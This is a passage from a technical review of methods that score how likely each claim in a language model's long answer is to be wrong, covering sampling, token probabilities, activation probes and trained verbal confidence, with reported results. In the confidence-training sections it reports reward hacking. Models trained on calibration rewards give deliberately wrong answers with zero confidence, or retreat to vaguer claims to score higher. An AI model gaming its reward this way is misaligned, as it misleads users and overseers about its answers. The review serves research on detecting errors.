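For all five models, claims about science and geography were harder to rank than claims in biographies, though overall accuracy was similar. This may be because more of the errors on these well-documented subjects recurred from answer to answer. For every model except GPT-4o, the ten new answers added less variety on these subjects than on biographies, relative to the number of claims in the original answer. But Bouchard and colleagues did not test this explanation, and faulty labels could also have lowered the results.

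A few new answers are enough for entailment scoring. Going from one new answer to three raised AUROC by about 0.05 to 0.07, while going beyond five usually added less than 0.01. The team didn't repeat this test for the graph or question-based scorers.

The scores worked less well as probabilities. Few claim-level scorers had an expected calibration error (ECE) below 0.1, and the ECE for plain entailment ranged from 0.10 to 0.17. A score of 0.77 is therefore closer to a measure of how often the model repeats the claim than to a 77% chance that the claim is correct.

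### Why questions worked poorly for small claims

Bouchard and colleagues use the claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor" to explain why scoring claims through questions gave weak results. The obvious question is "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?", but Ryan has worked as a comedian, writer, presenter, actress and singer. Even a model with accurate information could give a different correct answer each time, and the scorer would count the variation as uncertainty. "Who worked as an actor?" is worse, because thousands of names would be correct. "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" has one answer, but the question contains the claim, so agreement is weak evidence that the model would have produced the claim without being prompted with it.

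The original sentence listed all five professions, so it can become "What professions did Katherine Ryan hold?", which has a single complete answer. This helps explain why question-based scorers often did better on sentences than on claims, although sentences are harder to score in general. It may also explain why Farquhar and colleagues had more success with questions. They split each biography into about seven pieces, while Bouchard's team extracted more than 20 claims from most of theirs.

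Splitting a text into smaller claims makes each one easier to look up but can make it harder to ask the model about. The results in the table may also understate how well questions work, because Bouchard and colleagues used only one question per claim and their formula left the claim itself out of the comparison.

### What filtering removes

Claim scores can also be used to edit a text automatically. Jiang and colleagues discarded claims that scored below a threshold and had a model write a new answer from the rest. Because their graph included claims from several answers, the new text could contain true claims missing from the original. At a precision of 95%, their system produced 70% more true claims than the methods they compared it with.

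Bouchard and colleagues found that dropping the lower-scoring half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies raised the share of correct claims from 0.72 to about 0.90. This is a large improvement, but the accuracy figure doesn't reflect how many correct claims were lost. Of every 100 claims, 72 were correct before filtering. About 45 of the 50 that remained were correct, so the filter had removed about 27 correct claims along with about 23 wrong ones.

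The same figures suggest how useful the scores could be to a human checker. Someone who checked only the lower-scoring half of the claims would encounter about 82% of the errors, compared with 50% if they checked a random half. Slightly more than half of the claims they checked would be correct, but they could keep those claims, whereas the filter deletes them.

Filtering may also encourage overreliance. Bouchard and colleagues warn that a filtered answer can seem more confident while still containing errors, and that readers no longer see where the model was unsure. Their software therefore reports the original answer as well, with each claim's score and whether the filter kept that claim.

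### The cost of asking again

For each scorer, the main work is having the model write more text and then comparing the texts. The table shows this work for one answer with 25 claims, using the formulas and method descriptions of Bouchard and colleagues. It assumes ten new answers to the original question or, for the question-based scorer, one question per claim and six answers to each question.

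| Scorer | Additional model outputs | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment by whole answers | 11 | 250 |
| Matching to the nearest claim | 21 | 6,250 |
| Question about each claim | 176 | 125 |
| Graph of claims and answers | 31 | 750 |

The second column is only a rough guide to price because the outputs differ in length. Answers to questions about single claims are short, while the other methods need complete new biographies. Even so, entailment is the cheapest good option. With five new answers instead of ten, it would need six additional outputs and 125 comparisons, and it would probably rank claims almost as well.

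Comparisons take little computation if a small specialised model makes them. Bouchard and colleagues needed about 20 seconds per answer for entailment and about a minute for the graph on one modest graphics processor, not counting the time to write the texts. Using a large language model as the judge takes much more computation. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, writing the new answers took an average of 1,331 tokens (words or parts of words), but judging which answers supported which claims took 135,597, about a hundred times as many.

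### Errors that the model repeats

All these scorers measure a model's consistency, and a model can be consistently wrong. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail if a model has learned more false than true information about a subject. Sampling more answers would not help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of how often the model repeats the error.

A model can also repeat an error that it doesn't make consistently. Once it has started a biography from a false premise, it tends to add details that fit that premise. Fan and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B write five biographies of Rory Byrne, an engineer and car designer. One called him an Irish architect and credited him with a firm, a landmark tower and two awards. All 11 of its claims were wrong. Three of the five biographies called him an architect, so that claim had a support score of 0.60 and would not have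 been flagged at a threshold of 0.5.

Fan and colleagues designed IUQ (Interrogative Uncertainty Quantification) to catch such cases. It first counts how many of five answers support each claim. The model then writes up to three questions about the claim and answers each one three times, without seeing the biography. It then estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far these answers contradict the claim and everything before it in the biography. The claim's "faithfulness", F, is 1 minus the average contradiction.

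When asked about Byrne's profession, the model answered "architect" once and "civil engineer" twice. It rated the contradictions at 0.5, 1 and 1, so the claim's faithfulness was only 0.17. None of the three answers was right, but their disagreement with the biography showed a doubt that was not visible in the repeated biographies.

IUQ also carries doubt forward through the text. The weight for the i-th claim is

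W(c_i) = Σ (1 − F(c_j)) e^(−λ(i − j))

with the sum running from the first claim to the i-th. An unfaithful claim raises the weight of the claims after it, and the effect fades with distance at a rate set by λ. A false profession near the start therefore casts doubt on the firm and the awards that follow.

The published description is unclear about the last step. Its formula for uncertainty multiplies the support score by W, which would make a claim more uncertain as more answers supported it. In the discussion of Byrne, however, low faithfulness reduces the credit a claim gets for its support, which is what the method needs.

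Fan and colleagues tested IUQ with 50 subjects from each of two datasets. Its average AUROC over six models was 0.864 on biographies and 0.740 on LongFact, compared with 0.833 and 0.723 for counting support. When they compared the answers with the claims after the one in question, instead of those before it, the AUROC fell in 11 of 12 cases. This supports their view that models invent details to fit what they have already written.

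The improvement is modest for the number of extra tokens used. Fan and colleagues report that IUQ uses 47.3% more tokens than the graph method, but that comparison includes almost 100,000 tokens for grading claims against Wikipedia, which an ordinary user would not do. Without that step, the increase is about 80%. For GPT-4o on biographies, IUQ did no better than closeness centrality, with AUROCs of 0.748 and 0.749.

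Agreement may be less informative for stronger models, at least on biographies. In the comparison by Bouchard and colleagues, GPT-4o was the most accurate of the five models writing biographies, but its claims were the hardest to rank. Zhang and colleagues found their weakest correlation for GPT-4, the most accurate of their six models. They note that GPT-4 often declined to answer when it was unsure, which left fewer obviously doubtful answers to detect. A stronger model may also repeat a larger share of the errors it still makes. The newest models in these studies date from 2025, so the results may not hold for current ones.

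IUQ also cannot detect an error that the model makes both in its biographies and in its answers to direct questions. The false claim that Renholm died in Tromsø, which scored 0.84, could be such an error.

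## Scoring claims from the model's internal signals

A language model gives a probability to every word it might write next and then picks one. Open-box methods score claims from these probabilities, or from the numbers the model computes to produce them. The model doesn't have to write anything more, so the scores can be ready almost as soon as the text is.

### What a low word probability can mean

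The simplest open-box score multiplies the probabilities of the words in a claim:

c(s) = Π P(w_j | earlier words)

Here w_j is the j-th word of claim s. The score takes almost no extra computation, because the model has already computed the probabilities. But as with the sentence about Renholm's degree, a low probability may only mean that the model could have worded the claim differently or mentioned something else next, so true claims often score low.

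### Claim-conditioned probability

Claim-conditioned probability (CCP), which Fadeeva and colleagues introduced, tries to keep only the doubt about the fact. For each word, it takes the model's ten most probable candidates, including the word the model wrote. It puts each candidate in that word's place, and an entailment model compares the result with the original. A candidate that entails the original has the same meaning. One that contradicts it is a rival version of the same fact. The method drops candidates that do neither, since they probably belong to a different claim. The score for a word is

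CCP(w) = P(same meaning) / [P(same meaning) + P(rival version)]

The score for a claim is the product over its words, with function words such as "in" and "the" counting as 1.

Take two claims from the Renholm biography, that she wrote a popular book (true) and that she led three expeditions (false). Suppose the model was certain of every word except these:

| Word written | Same meaning | Rival version | Neither | Plain probability | CCP |
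|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "wrote" | wrote 0.50, authored 0.20 | none | married 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| "book" | book 0.70, guide 0.20 | column 0.10 | none | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| "three" | three 0.45 | four 0.30, five 0.15 | several 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Plain multiplication gives the claim about the book 0.35 and the claim about the expeditions 0.45, so a checker would look up the book claim first, even though it is true. CCP gives them 0.90 and 0.50, which reverses the order.

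CCP had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.71 on English biographies written by three open models, compared with 0.59 to 0.64 for plain multiplication. The gain was smaller for GPT-3.5 Turbo (0.58 against 0.54), possibly because OpenAI's interface returned only five candidates per word. These figures are based on automatic labels. On 100 claims that people labelled, CCP reached 0.78 and FActScore 0.72, even though FActScore consults Wikipedia. That sample is too small to show that CCP is better than FActScore, but it suggests that the automatic labels understated CCP's performance.

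CCP's AUROC fell by 0.07 when Fadeeva and colleagues gave the entailment model the whole sentence so far instead of only the words belonging to the claim. The rival versions then had so much text in common that the model classified too many of them as equivalent. CCP also treats the earlier text as correct, so it could give high scores to details that follow from an earlier mistake, like those in the false biography of Rory Byrne.

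Fadeeva and colleagues found that running an entailment model on ten candidates for every word added 3 to 8% to the time needed to write the text. *Kernel Token Contradiction* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2026), which used other models and hardware, reports increases of 46% with a graphics processor and up to 369% without one. Its method, KTC, replaces the entailment model with counts from Wikipedia of which tokens most often appear next to each candidate. If the model divides its probability between "699" and "499" while writing a price of $1,699, KTC treats the two as rivals because they have similar neighbours. It doesn't treat "an" and "the" as rivals, since their neighbours differ. KTC gives a token high uncertainty only if the model divided its probability among rivals. This is a cruder test than entailment, because a pair of candidates gets the same rating in every sentence, but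 it added only 5.6% to the running time on an ordinary processor.

Dentan and colleagues compared the methods on 9,359 claims from 16 models in four languages. CCP had the best AUROC overall, with KTC slightly behind. But KTC raised fewer false alarms among the claims each method ranked as most doubtful, which is the part of the ranking that matters most to someone who can check only a few claims. At thresholds that catch up to a fifth of the errors, an average of 78% of KTC's flags were real errors, compared with 69% of CCP's.

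### Probes that score entities as they appear

As a model processes a token, each of its layers computes a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as its input. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability:

p_i = σ(w · h_i + b)

Here h_i is the list of activations for token i, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. In the work described next, p_i is the probability that the token belongs to a wrong entity, so a high value indicates a likely error.

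Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes for long answers. They started with the 2,280 prompts in LongFact and added about ten times as many new ones, including requests for biographies, summaries of legal cases and research overviews with citations. They then had five open models answer samples of these prompts, with instructions to give as many names, dates and numbers as possible.

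Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, then used web search to label each person, organisation, place, date, quantity and citation in the answers as supported, not supported or impossible to verify. The team counted the last two as errors. A person checked 50 of the labels and agreed with 84% of them. The team also planted 904 errors in 100 accurate texts. Claude found 81% of them but wrongly rejected 16% of the unchanged entities.

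Sometimes only part of a wrong entity is wrong. In "born in 2002", the error may lie entirely in the last two digits, and a probe trained to flag every token would learn to flag "born" as well. Training therefore starts with a penalty for each misjudged token and gradually shifts to a penalty based on the highest-scoring token in each entity. The probe then has to give a high score to at least one token in a wrong entity and low scores to all tokens in a correct one. In testing, each entity gets the score of its highest-scoring token.

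The team also trained a stronger version with LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights inserted throughout the model. Unlike a linear probe, adapters can change what the model writes. Adding a penalty for such changes kept the smaller Llama model's output close to the original, and the AUROC stayed at 0.89.

The table gives the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. To compute semantic entropy, the researchers had the model write ten continuations from the point just before each entity and measured how much their meanings differed. For the short trivia questions and the mathematics problems, they sampled ten complete answers instead.

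| Test | Word probability | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Medical answers | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The difference is large enough to matter to a checker. Suppose an answer contains 100 entities, 20 of them wrong, and the threshold is set so that one in ten correct entities gets a flag. At the rates for long factual answers, the probe with adapters would flag about 14 of the errors and semantic entropy about 8. Each method would also flag 8 correct entities. The probe would still miss about six errors, and Obeso and colleagues consider their probes too unreliable for high-stakes use.

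Part of the probes' advantage may come from the labels. The probes learned from the same labeller that graded the long answers in the test, so they could pick up its habits, such as rejecting obscure details it couldn't verify. The sampling method couldn't learn these habits. The medical questions, from a benchmark called HealthBench, were new to the probes, but medicine was one of the subjects in the training prompts.

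The mathematics result is more surprising because the training data had no labelled mathematical reasoning. However, it shows only that the probes can distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The researchers scored each solution by its highest token score and did not test whether the mistake occurred at that token. For the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy did slightly better than the linear probe on these problems, at 0.852 against 0.845.

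Probes also work on text written by other models. When Obeso and colleagues ran one model's answers through a second model with a probe, the AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of its value on the second model's own answers. Someone could therefore score a closed model's text by running it through an open model, though this means processing the text again. But the tests covered only open models of up to 70 billion parameters, and every probe did worse on answers from the larger ones. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a small model may lack the knowledge to recognise some correct facts in a larger model's answer.

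### Why entities are easier to score than claims

An entity occupies a specific run of tokens, so a probe can score it as soon as the model finishes writing it. A claim often isn't complete until the end of the sentence, and a language model then has to extract and reword it. The reworded claim may no longer match the original tokens. Fadeeva and colleagues had to leave out about 5% of the claims from one model because they could not match them to words in its text.

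However, entity scoring can miss a wrong relation between correctly named things, such as "led" in place of "joined". Five of the seven errors in her biography involve a number, a date or a place. The other two, that she married a painter and that she won a national prize, contain none of these, so a strict entity scorer would have nothing to score in them.

The labeller that Obeso and colleagues used sometimes marked a whole phrase when it couldn't attribute an error to one name. Its longer spans include "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946" and a clause about why the US Senate never ratified a treaty. But half of the spans were no longer than five tokens, and the probes had far fewer examples of false relations to learn from. The published error rates cover only the spans that the labeller marked, so they don't show how many errors lay elsewhere or how often a probe would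 flag ordinary words.

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) uses two probes on Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model. The first marks where each checkable entity begins and ends, and the second estimates the probability that the entity is wrong. They found that they needed both to catch errors reliably. They also report that the probabilities were well calibrated, which would make them more useful to a checker than a ranking alone. Their main aim was to train the model to correct itself, and for that purpose probes cost about a ninetieth as much as a grader with web search.

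### Uncertainty heads

Trained methods can also score whole claims if another model extracts the claims and links them to their tokens. In *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) attach an "uncertainty head", a small neural network of about ten million parameters, to an unchanged model. For each token, the head receives the probabilities of the most likely candidates, the attention weights for the preceding few tokens (which measure how much the model drew on each of them) and a marker showing whether the token belongs to the claim. The head processes the whole text, averages its results over the claim's tokens and gives the probability that the claim is wrong.

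To train a head for Mistral 7B, a small open model, the team had the model write 3,300 biographies. GPT-4o split these into almost 58,000 claims and labelled them. Labelling a set this size cost about 100 dollars per model, far less than human labelling would.

Shelmanov and colleagues used AUPRC to measure how well the heads found errors. Random guessing gets an AUPRC equal to the share of claims that are wrong. On biographies, guessing scored 0.29, CCP 0.50 and the head 0.66. The head also beat CCP by 0.10 to 0.23 on seven subjects absent from its training, such as cities, films and historical events. A head for another model, trained only on English biographies, beat CCP in Russian, Chinese and German too. The first head still raised many false alarms where errors were rare. On books, where 11% of claims were wrong, it scored 0.40 and CCP 0.17.

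Attention weights proved more useful than activations. When the team trained the same kind of head on activations alone, its AUPRC on biographies fell from 0.64 to 0.58 in a separate validation test, and it began to overfit after one to three passes through the data. Shelmanov and colleagues think activations carry too much information about the subject matter. The entity probes succeeded with activations, but they were trained on a much wider range of subjects, which may have kept them from learning to recognize topics instead of errors.

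Other researchers have begun to reuse the design. *Gaokerena* (2026), which presents a family of small Persian medical models, adapts the head and trains it only on tokens that belong to claims, so headings and punctuation don't affect the training.

It is less clear whether more complex probes improve on linear ones. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, replaced the linear probe with a multi-layer network and trained it on the data from Obeso and colleagues. They report that AUROC rose from 0.90 to 0.95 on long factual answers, but that the linear probe did slightly better on medical answers. However, their results list identical figures for AUROC and accuracy in every row. These two measures would hardly ever match, so at least one column is probably wrong. Their scores are also for single tokens, so they can't be compared directly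 with scores for entities.

### Choosing between internal signals and sampling

The table sets these methods beside the best of the inexpensive sampling scorers. The times don't include splitting the text into claims.

| Method | Access needed | Labelled training data | Added work per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplied word probabilities | Probability of each word written | None | Almost none |
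| CCP | Several candidates per word, with probabilities | None | 3 to 46% more time with a graphics processor |
| KTC | Several candidates per word, with probabilities | None | About 6% more time |
| Entity probe | Activations | 2,000 or more long answers | Almost none |
| Uncertainty head | Attention weights and probabilities | About 3,300 biographies | About 5% more time |
| Entailment between sampled answers | Text only | None | Five to ten new answers |

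The choice of method often depends on access to the model's internals. Sampling is the obvious choice for a closed model, unless the user is willing to run the text through an open model with a probe. Even in open models, some internal signals can be hard to obtain. Dentan and colleagues excluded one attention-based method from their tests because fast modern software doesn't make the attention weights available, and uncertainty heads would face the same problem.

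Someone who will spend ten minutes checking a biography can wait a minute for the scores. Immediate scores are more valuable when software has to warn a reader during a conversation or stop the model before it finishes a doubtful answer. Sampling needs no preparation but multiplies the cost of every answer, whereas a probe or head needs labelled data at the start and then adds very little cost per answer. An organisation that checks thousands of similar reports from one open model would probably recover the cost of training a probe or head, while someone with a few documents would not.

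The evidence on accuracy favours trained methods, but the comparison is incomplete. Obeso and colleagues showed that probes beat semantic entropy on the same entities. Neither they nor Shelmanov and colleagues tested the entailment scorer that did best in Bouchard and colleagues' comparison. That scorer's AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.79 on biographies are lower than the probes', but the two sets of results were measured with different models, labels and units.

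Sampling may be more robust to changes in the prompt. When Bakman and colleagues told GPT-4o mini to answer confidently and without hesitation, methods based on word probabilities got noticeably worse at detecting wrong answers, while methods that compared several answers were less affected. Like sampling, uncertainty heads can't help when a model is confident in misinformation, as Shelmanov and colleagues acknowledge.

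Users with access to both kinds of signal can combine them. Bakman and colleagues did this for trivia questions answered by GPT-4o mini, using 100 example questions to put the available scores on a common scale and then averaging them. The average reached 0.83, compared with 0.77 for the best single method, on a measure where 0 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. The researchers tested combinations only on trivia and school mathematics, so the gain for claims in long answers is unknown.

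## Training a model to state its confidence claim by claim

A model can also write its own confidence scores, adding a number such as 0.9 or 0.3 after each statement. The reader then gets the text and its scores in a single pass, without the extra answers that sampling requires or access to the model's internals.

Without special training, models are bad at stating their confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Their stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones hardly better than chance, while linear probes reached AUROCs of roughly 0.6 to 0.8 on the same questions. Training aims to make the confidence stated in the text reflect what the probes detect.

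### Doubt in words

Early attempts used words instead of numbers. In *LoGU*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) taught models to admit doubt about particular facts in a long answer. They split a model's answers into claims and checked each claim against reference texts. GPT-4o then rewrote some of the wrong claims as admissions of doubt, such as "I am not sure when Ida Renholm retired", and reassembled the answer. They first trained the model to imitate these answers, then trained it on pairs of answers in which the better one expressed doubt about wrong claims and the worse one about correct claims.

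In biographies by Mistral 7B, wrong claims fell from 27.9 to 6.5 per answer, but correct claims also fell, from 17.7 to 12.3. The trained model more often named the specific fact it was missing, such as a date of birth. A model that was only asked to express doubt tended to write that it had no detailed information about someone's early life, which gives a checker little to look up.

Such admissions are all-or-nothing, so a checker can't rank them or choose a stricter threshold. They also omit the doubtful claim, so the reader has no starting point for checking, whereas "retired in 1996, 0.3" would provide a date to verify.

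In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B to express degrees of doubt with phrases such as "I estimate a 30% chance of...". They rewarded texts that helped a reader give calibrated answers to related questions. This reward depends on how useful the text is to readers, but giving calibrated answers is not the same as finding errors. Phrases within sentences are also harder for software to sort than numbers in a fixed format.

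### A number after every sentence

In *LoVeC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B to end each sentence with a tag containing a whole number from 0 to 10, which stands for a confidence between 0 and 1. The trained models can also add tags to an existing text, one sentence at a time.

GPT-4o labeled each sentence on the same scale, comparing it with search results or Wikipedia and rating it from 0 (completely wrong) to 10 (completely correct). On 312 sentences, its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the average of two human annotators, whose own ratings correlated at 0.91. Because the ratings measure degrees of correctness, a confidence of 0.5 can mean that the sentence is probably half right, or that it is equally likely to be right or wrong.

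The model first learned the format by imitating correctly tagged answers. After that, Zhang and colleagues tried two kinds of training:

- **Direct preference optimisation (DPO)** uses pairs of answers and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one. Both answers in a pair had the same sentences, but one had GPT-4o's ratings as its scores and the other had random wrong scores.
- **Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO)** is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and training favours those that earn more than the group's average.

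The GRPO reward starts from the logarithmic score:

L = f ln c + (1 − f) ln(1 − c)

Here c is the stated confidence and f is the correctness rating, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The published code converts L to r = 10(1 + L/6.91), raises r to the power 1.5 while keeping its sign, and adds a bonus of 1.5f for correctness. For sentences that are entirely right or wrong, this gives:

| Stated confidence | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong | Average if 90% likely to be correct | Average if 30% likely to be correct |
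|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 32.4 | 17.2 | 30.9 | 21.8 |
| 0.3 | 25.2 | 29.2 | 25.6 | 28.0 |

A model that always wrote 0.9 would score well on its reliable sentences but poorly on its doubtful ones, so it would score higher overall by writing 0.9 only for the reliable sentences and 0.3 for the doubtful ones.

### Why honesty earns the most

Suppose a sentence has probability p of being correct and the model states confidence c. The average logarithmic score is then p ln c + (1 − p) ln(1 − c). Its slope with respect to c, p/c − (1 − p)/(1 − c), is zero only when c = p, so the model scores highest by stating the true probability. A reward with this property is called a proper scoring rule. Another is the Brier reward, −(c − z)², where z is 1 for a correct sentence and 0 for a wrong one.

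LoVeC has this property only approximately, because it raises the reward to the power 1.5. For a sentence with a 90% chance of being correct, the best confidence is about 0.92, which still rounds to 0.9. The penalty for a confident error is so large that writing 10 is the best choice only when the chance of being correct is above about 98.5%.

Other rewards encourage different behaviour. The table takes a statement with a 70% chance of being correct.

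| Reward | Best confidence to state | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | Any | Overconfidence |
| 1 minus the gap between c and z | 1.0 | Only extreme scores |
| Brier or logarithmic score alone | 0.7 | Deliberate errors with a confidence of 0 |
| Correctness plus Brier | 0.7 | Honest scores and the best available answer |

Zhang and colleagues tried a linear reward like the one in the second row. On a set of questions about topics that chatbot users ask about, the calibration error was 0.108, compared with 0.025 for the logarithmic reward. The scores did not all go to the extremes, perhaps because the labels were graded, in which case the best policy under this reward is to state the median rating.

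The deliberate errors arise because a model can get a perfect calibration score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a small open model, with each of the two proper scores alone, and its accuracy fell below 0.1% on every dataset. Adding 1 to the logarithmic score for a correct answer did not always prevent deliberate errors, because they still earned more whenever the chance of being correct was below about 65%. On questions with some of the source texts missing, accuracy was 20% for easy questions and 2% for hard ones, compared with 63% and 21% after training for correctness alone. The model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

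In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) proved that adding the Brier reward to a correctness reward of 1 avoids the problem. If a model honestly reports its probability p of being correct, its average reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with p. On questions that require combining several texts, this reward lowered the ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 and accuracy from 63.0% to 62.1%. However, the model gave only a single confidence score to each answer as a whole.

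By this standard, LoVeC's reward is risky. A sentence that is certainly false gets 31.6 with a confidence of 0, while a sentence with an even chance of being true gets only 27.7 with a matching confidence of 0.5. Yet Zhang and colleagues found no sign that the model exploited this. After GRPO, its answers averaged 131 words instead of 134, and their factuality was 0.73 instead of 0.72. Training made only one pass through the data and penalised large departures from the original model, which may have prevented the problem.

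### What LoVeC gains

The main comparison was with LUQ, which scores sentences by sampling. The table gives results for biographies written by Llama 3 8B. Because the labels are graded, the researchers used rank correlation instead of AUROC to measure ranking.

| Method | Rank correlation (higher is better) | Calibration error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| LUQ | 0.638 | 0.295 |
| LoVeC, imitation only | 0.589 | 0.261 |
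| LoVeC with DPO | 0.674 | 0.061 |
| LoVeC with GRPO | 0.687 | 0.111 |
| Average of LUQ and LoVeC with DPO | 0.725 | 0.180 |

Most of the improvement is in calibration, which is easier to fix afterwards than ranking. On PopQA, a set of questions about people, cities, films and companies, the DPO version of LoVeC ranked sentences no better than LUQ (0.626 against 0.625). The stronger case for LoVeC is its speed, since it processed 792 questions about 20 times as fast as LUQ. Averaging the two methods' scores gave the best ranking, but this requires sampling and so loses the speed advantage. Zhang and colleagues did not compare LoVeC with claim-level scorers or with probes.

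Imitation probably did worse because it treats the numbers as unrelated words, so if the right score is 8, it counts 7 and 0 as equally wrong. After GRPO, the model's probabilities followed the order of the scale. For one false sentence, its most likely score was 2, followed by 3, 4 and 5. For the model trained only by imitation, the most likely score was 0, followed by 10.

In one published example, the model was asked about *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, a US Supreme Court case on expert evidence. It wrote that the job of evaluating such evidence had passed to a panel of scientific advisers. This is false, but the claim had a confidence score of 0.8. The last sentence of the same answer correctly gave the role to the trial judge and scored 1.0. A reader might notice the contradiction, but a checker who reviewed only low-scoring claims would miss the error.

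### Learning from an imperfect judge

Even perfect training teaches the model to predict the judge's verdict, which may differ from the truth. Suppose a statement has a 90% chance of being true, and the judge is right about 90% of true statements and 90% of false ones. The judge will approve the statement with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so the model does best in training by stating a confidence of 0.82 instead of 0.9.

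As with the entity probes, using the same judge for training and testing can hide this problem, and GPT-4o labelled both the DPO training data and the test answers. The GRPO version is stronger evidence because its training judge was a copy of the original Llama model with access to the evidence. When Llama also replaced GPT-4o for making the DPO pairs, the calibration error on the chatbot questions rose only from 0.054 to 0.078, and the rank correlation fell from 0.621 to 0.604.

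*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) avoids using a factual judge. Its reward compares each sentence's stated confidence with the consistency of the model's candidate answers, regardless of whether the sentence is correct. This makes labels easier to obtain, but the reward would favor stated confidence near 1 for a falsehood that the model repeats consistently.

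### Separating calibration from content

CURE, the method in *Think Through Uncertainty*, scores claims instead of sentences. The model first reasons about the question and notes what is uncertain, then lists separate claims with a confidence score for each. It writes the final answer from the claims that score at least 0.8 and shows their scores in the text.

The researchers taught Llama 3.1 8B the format with about 3,000 example answers. They checked the claims with VeriScore and had a larger Llama model correct the scores to above 0.8 for supported claims, about 0.5 for inconclusive ones and near 0 for unsupported ones. They then used a round of reinforcement learning to reward claims that were relevant, verifiable and consistent with the model's reasoning.

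The researchers found that rewarding accuracy and calibration together worked badly because GRPO compares whole answers. Suppose answer A contains ten correct claims, all scored 0.95, and answer B contains six correct claims scored 0.9 and four wrong ones scored 0.3. A checker could use B's scores to find the errors. But if each claim earns 1 − (c − z)² for calibration, A gets 9.98 and B only 9.58. Training therefore favours A, including its uniform scores of 0.95. In the experiment, about 95% of scores ended up above 0.9.

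CURE instead uses DPO with pairs of answers that contain the same claims. The researchers took the worst-calibrated of four answers and had the larger Llama model correct its confidence scores and its reasoning about confidence. The claims stayed unchanged, so the corrected answer can be better only in how it expresses confidence. LoVeC's DPO pairs have the same advantage.

The last stage trains the model for accuracy. The reward for each claim is z − 0.6, which is 0.4 if the claim is correct and −0.6 if it is wrong. Including a claim therefore raises the expected reward only if the claim has more than a 60% chance of being correct. The reward applies only to the words of the claims, so it does not directly train the model to change its confidence scores.

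The table shows the results on FactBench, a set of questions that tend to produce false answers.

| Training | Correct claims | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, scored by word probabilities | 77.1% | 0.541 | 0.162 |
| Format and claim quality | 78.1% | 0.605 | 0.157 |
| Then accuracy and calibration together (best version) | 83.9% | 0.621 | 0.143 |
| Or DPO for calibration | 82.5% | 0.648 | 0.159 |
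| DPO, then accuracy | 84.4% | 0.667 | 0.136 |

Using GRPO for calibration alone gave an AUROC of 0.602, so separating the two goals without the matched pairs was not enough. DPO was meant to improve calibration, but it improved the ranking and left the ECE almost unchanged.

Results were weaker on biographies. The share of correct claims rose from 45.7% to 65.9%, but the AUROC was 0.676, compared with 0.691 for the original model's word probabilities, and the ECE rose from 0.124 to 0.189. The evidence that CURE makes text more accurate is therefore stronger than the evidence that it helps someone check the text. By default, CURE also removes all claims with confidence below 0.8, which are the ones a checker would most want to see.

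### Safer claims and vaguer ones

A model can earn higher scores by making vaguer claims. One of the examples used to teach CURE's format concerns the 1886 Haymarket affair, a violent labour protest in Chicago. It gives a confidence of 0.4 to the claim that police killed two demonstrators the day before, and 0.95 to the claim that they killed several. Both confidence values are reasonable, but the final answer includes only the vaguer claim. Similarly, a model could replace Renholm's three expeditions with "several". That would remove the error, but the reader would no longer have a specific number to look up.

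CURE's relevance requirement discourages true statements that don't address the question, but a vague statement can still be relevant. When the researchers raised the penalty applied to every claim from 0.6 to 1, even a correct claim added nothing to the reward, and the model became more cautious and covered fewer of the facts in the reference answers.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains claim scores through a single combined score, either their product or the lowest of them. This creates a different ambiguity, because several sets of claim scores can give the same combined score. Ten claims at 0.95 have a product of about 0.60, and so do nine claims at 1 and one at 0.60, but only the second set helps a checker decide where to look. Using the lowest score ignores differences among all the other claims.

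### Why scores cluster at a few values

Models also tend to use only a few numbers to state their confidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that 91.4% of the confidence scores from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%, compared with 61.1% for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Rounding does little harm if the scores cover the whole scale, but they often do not.

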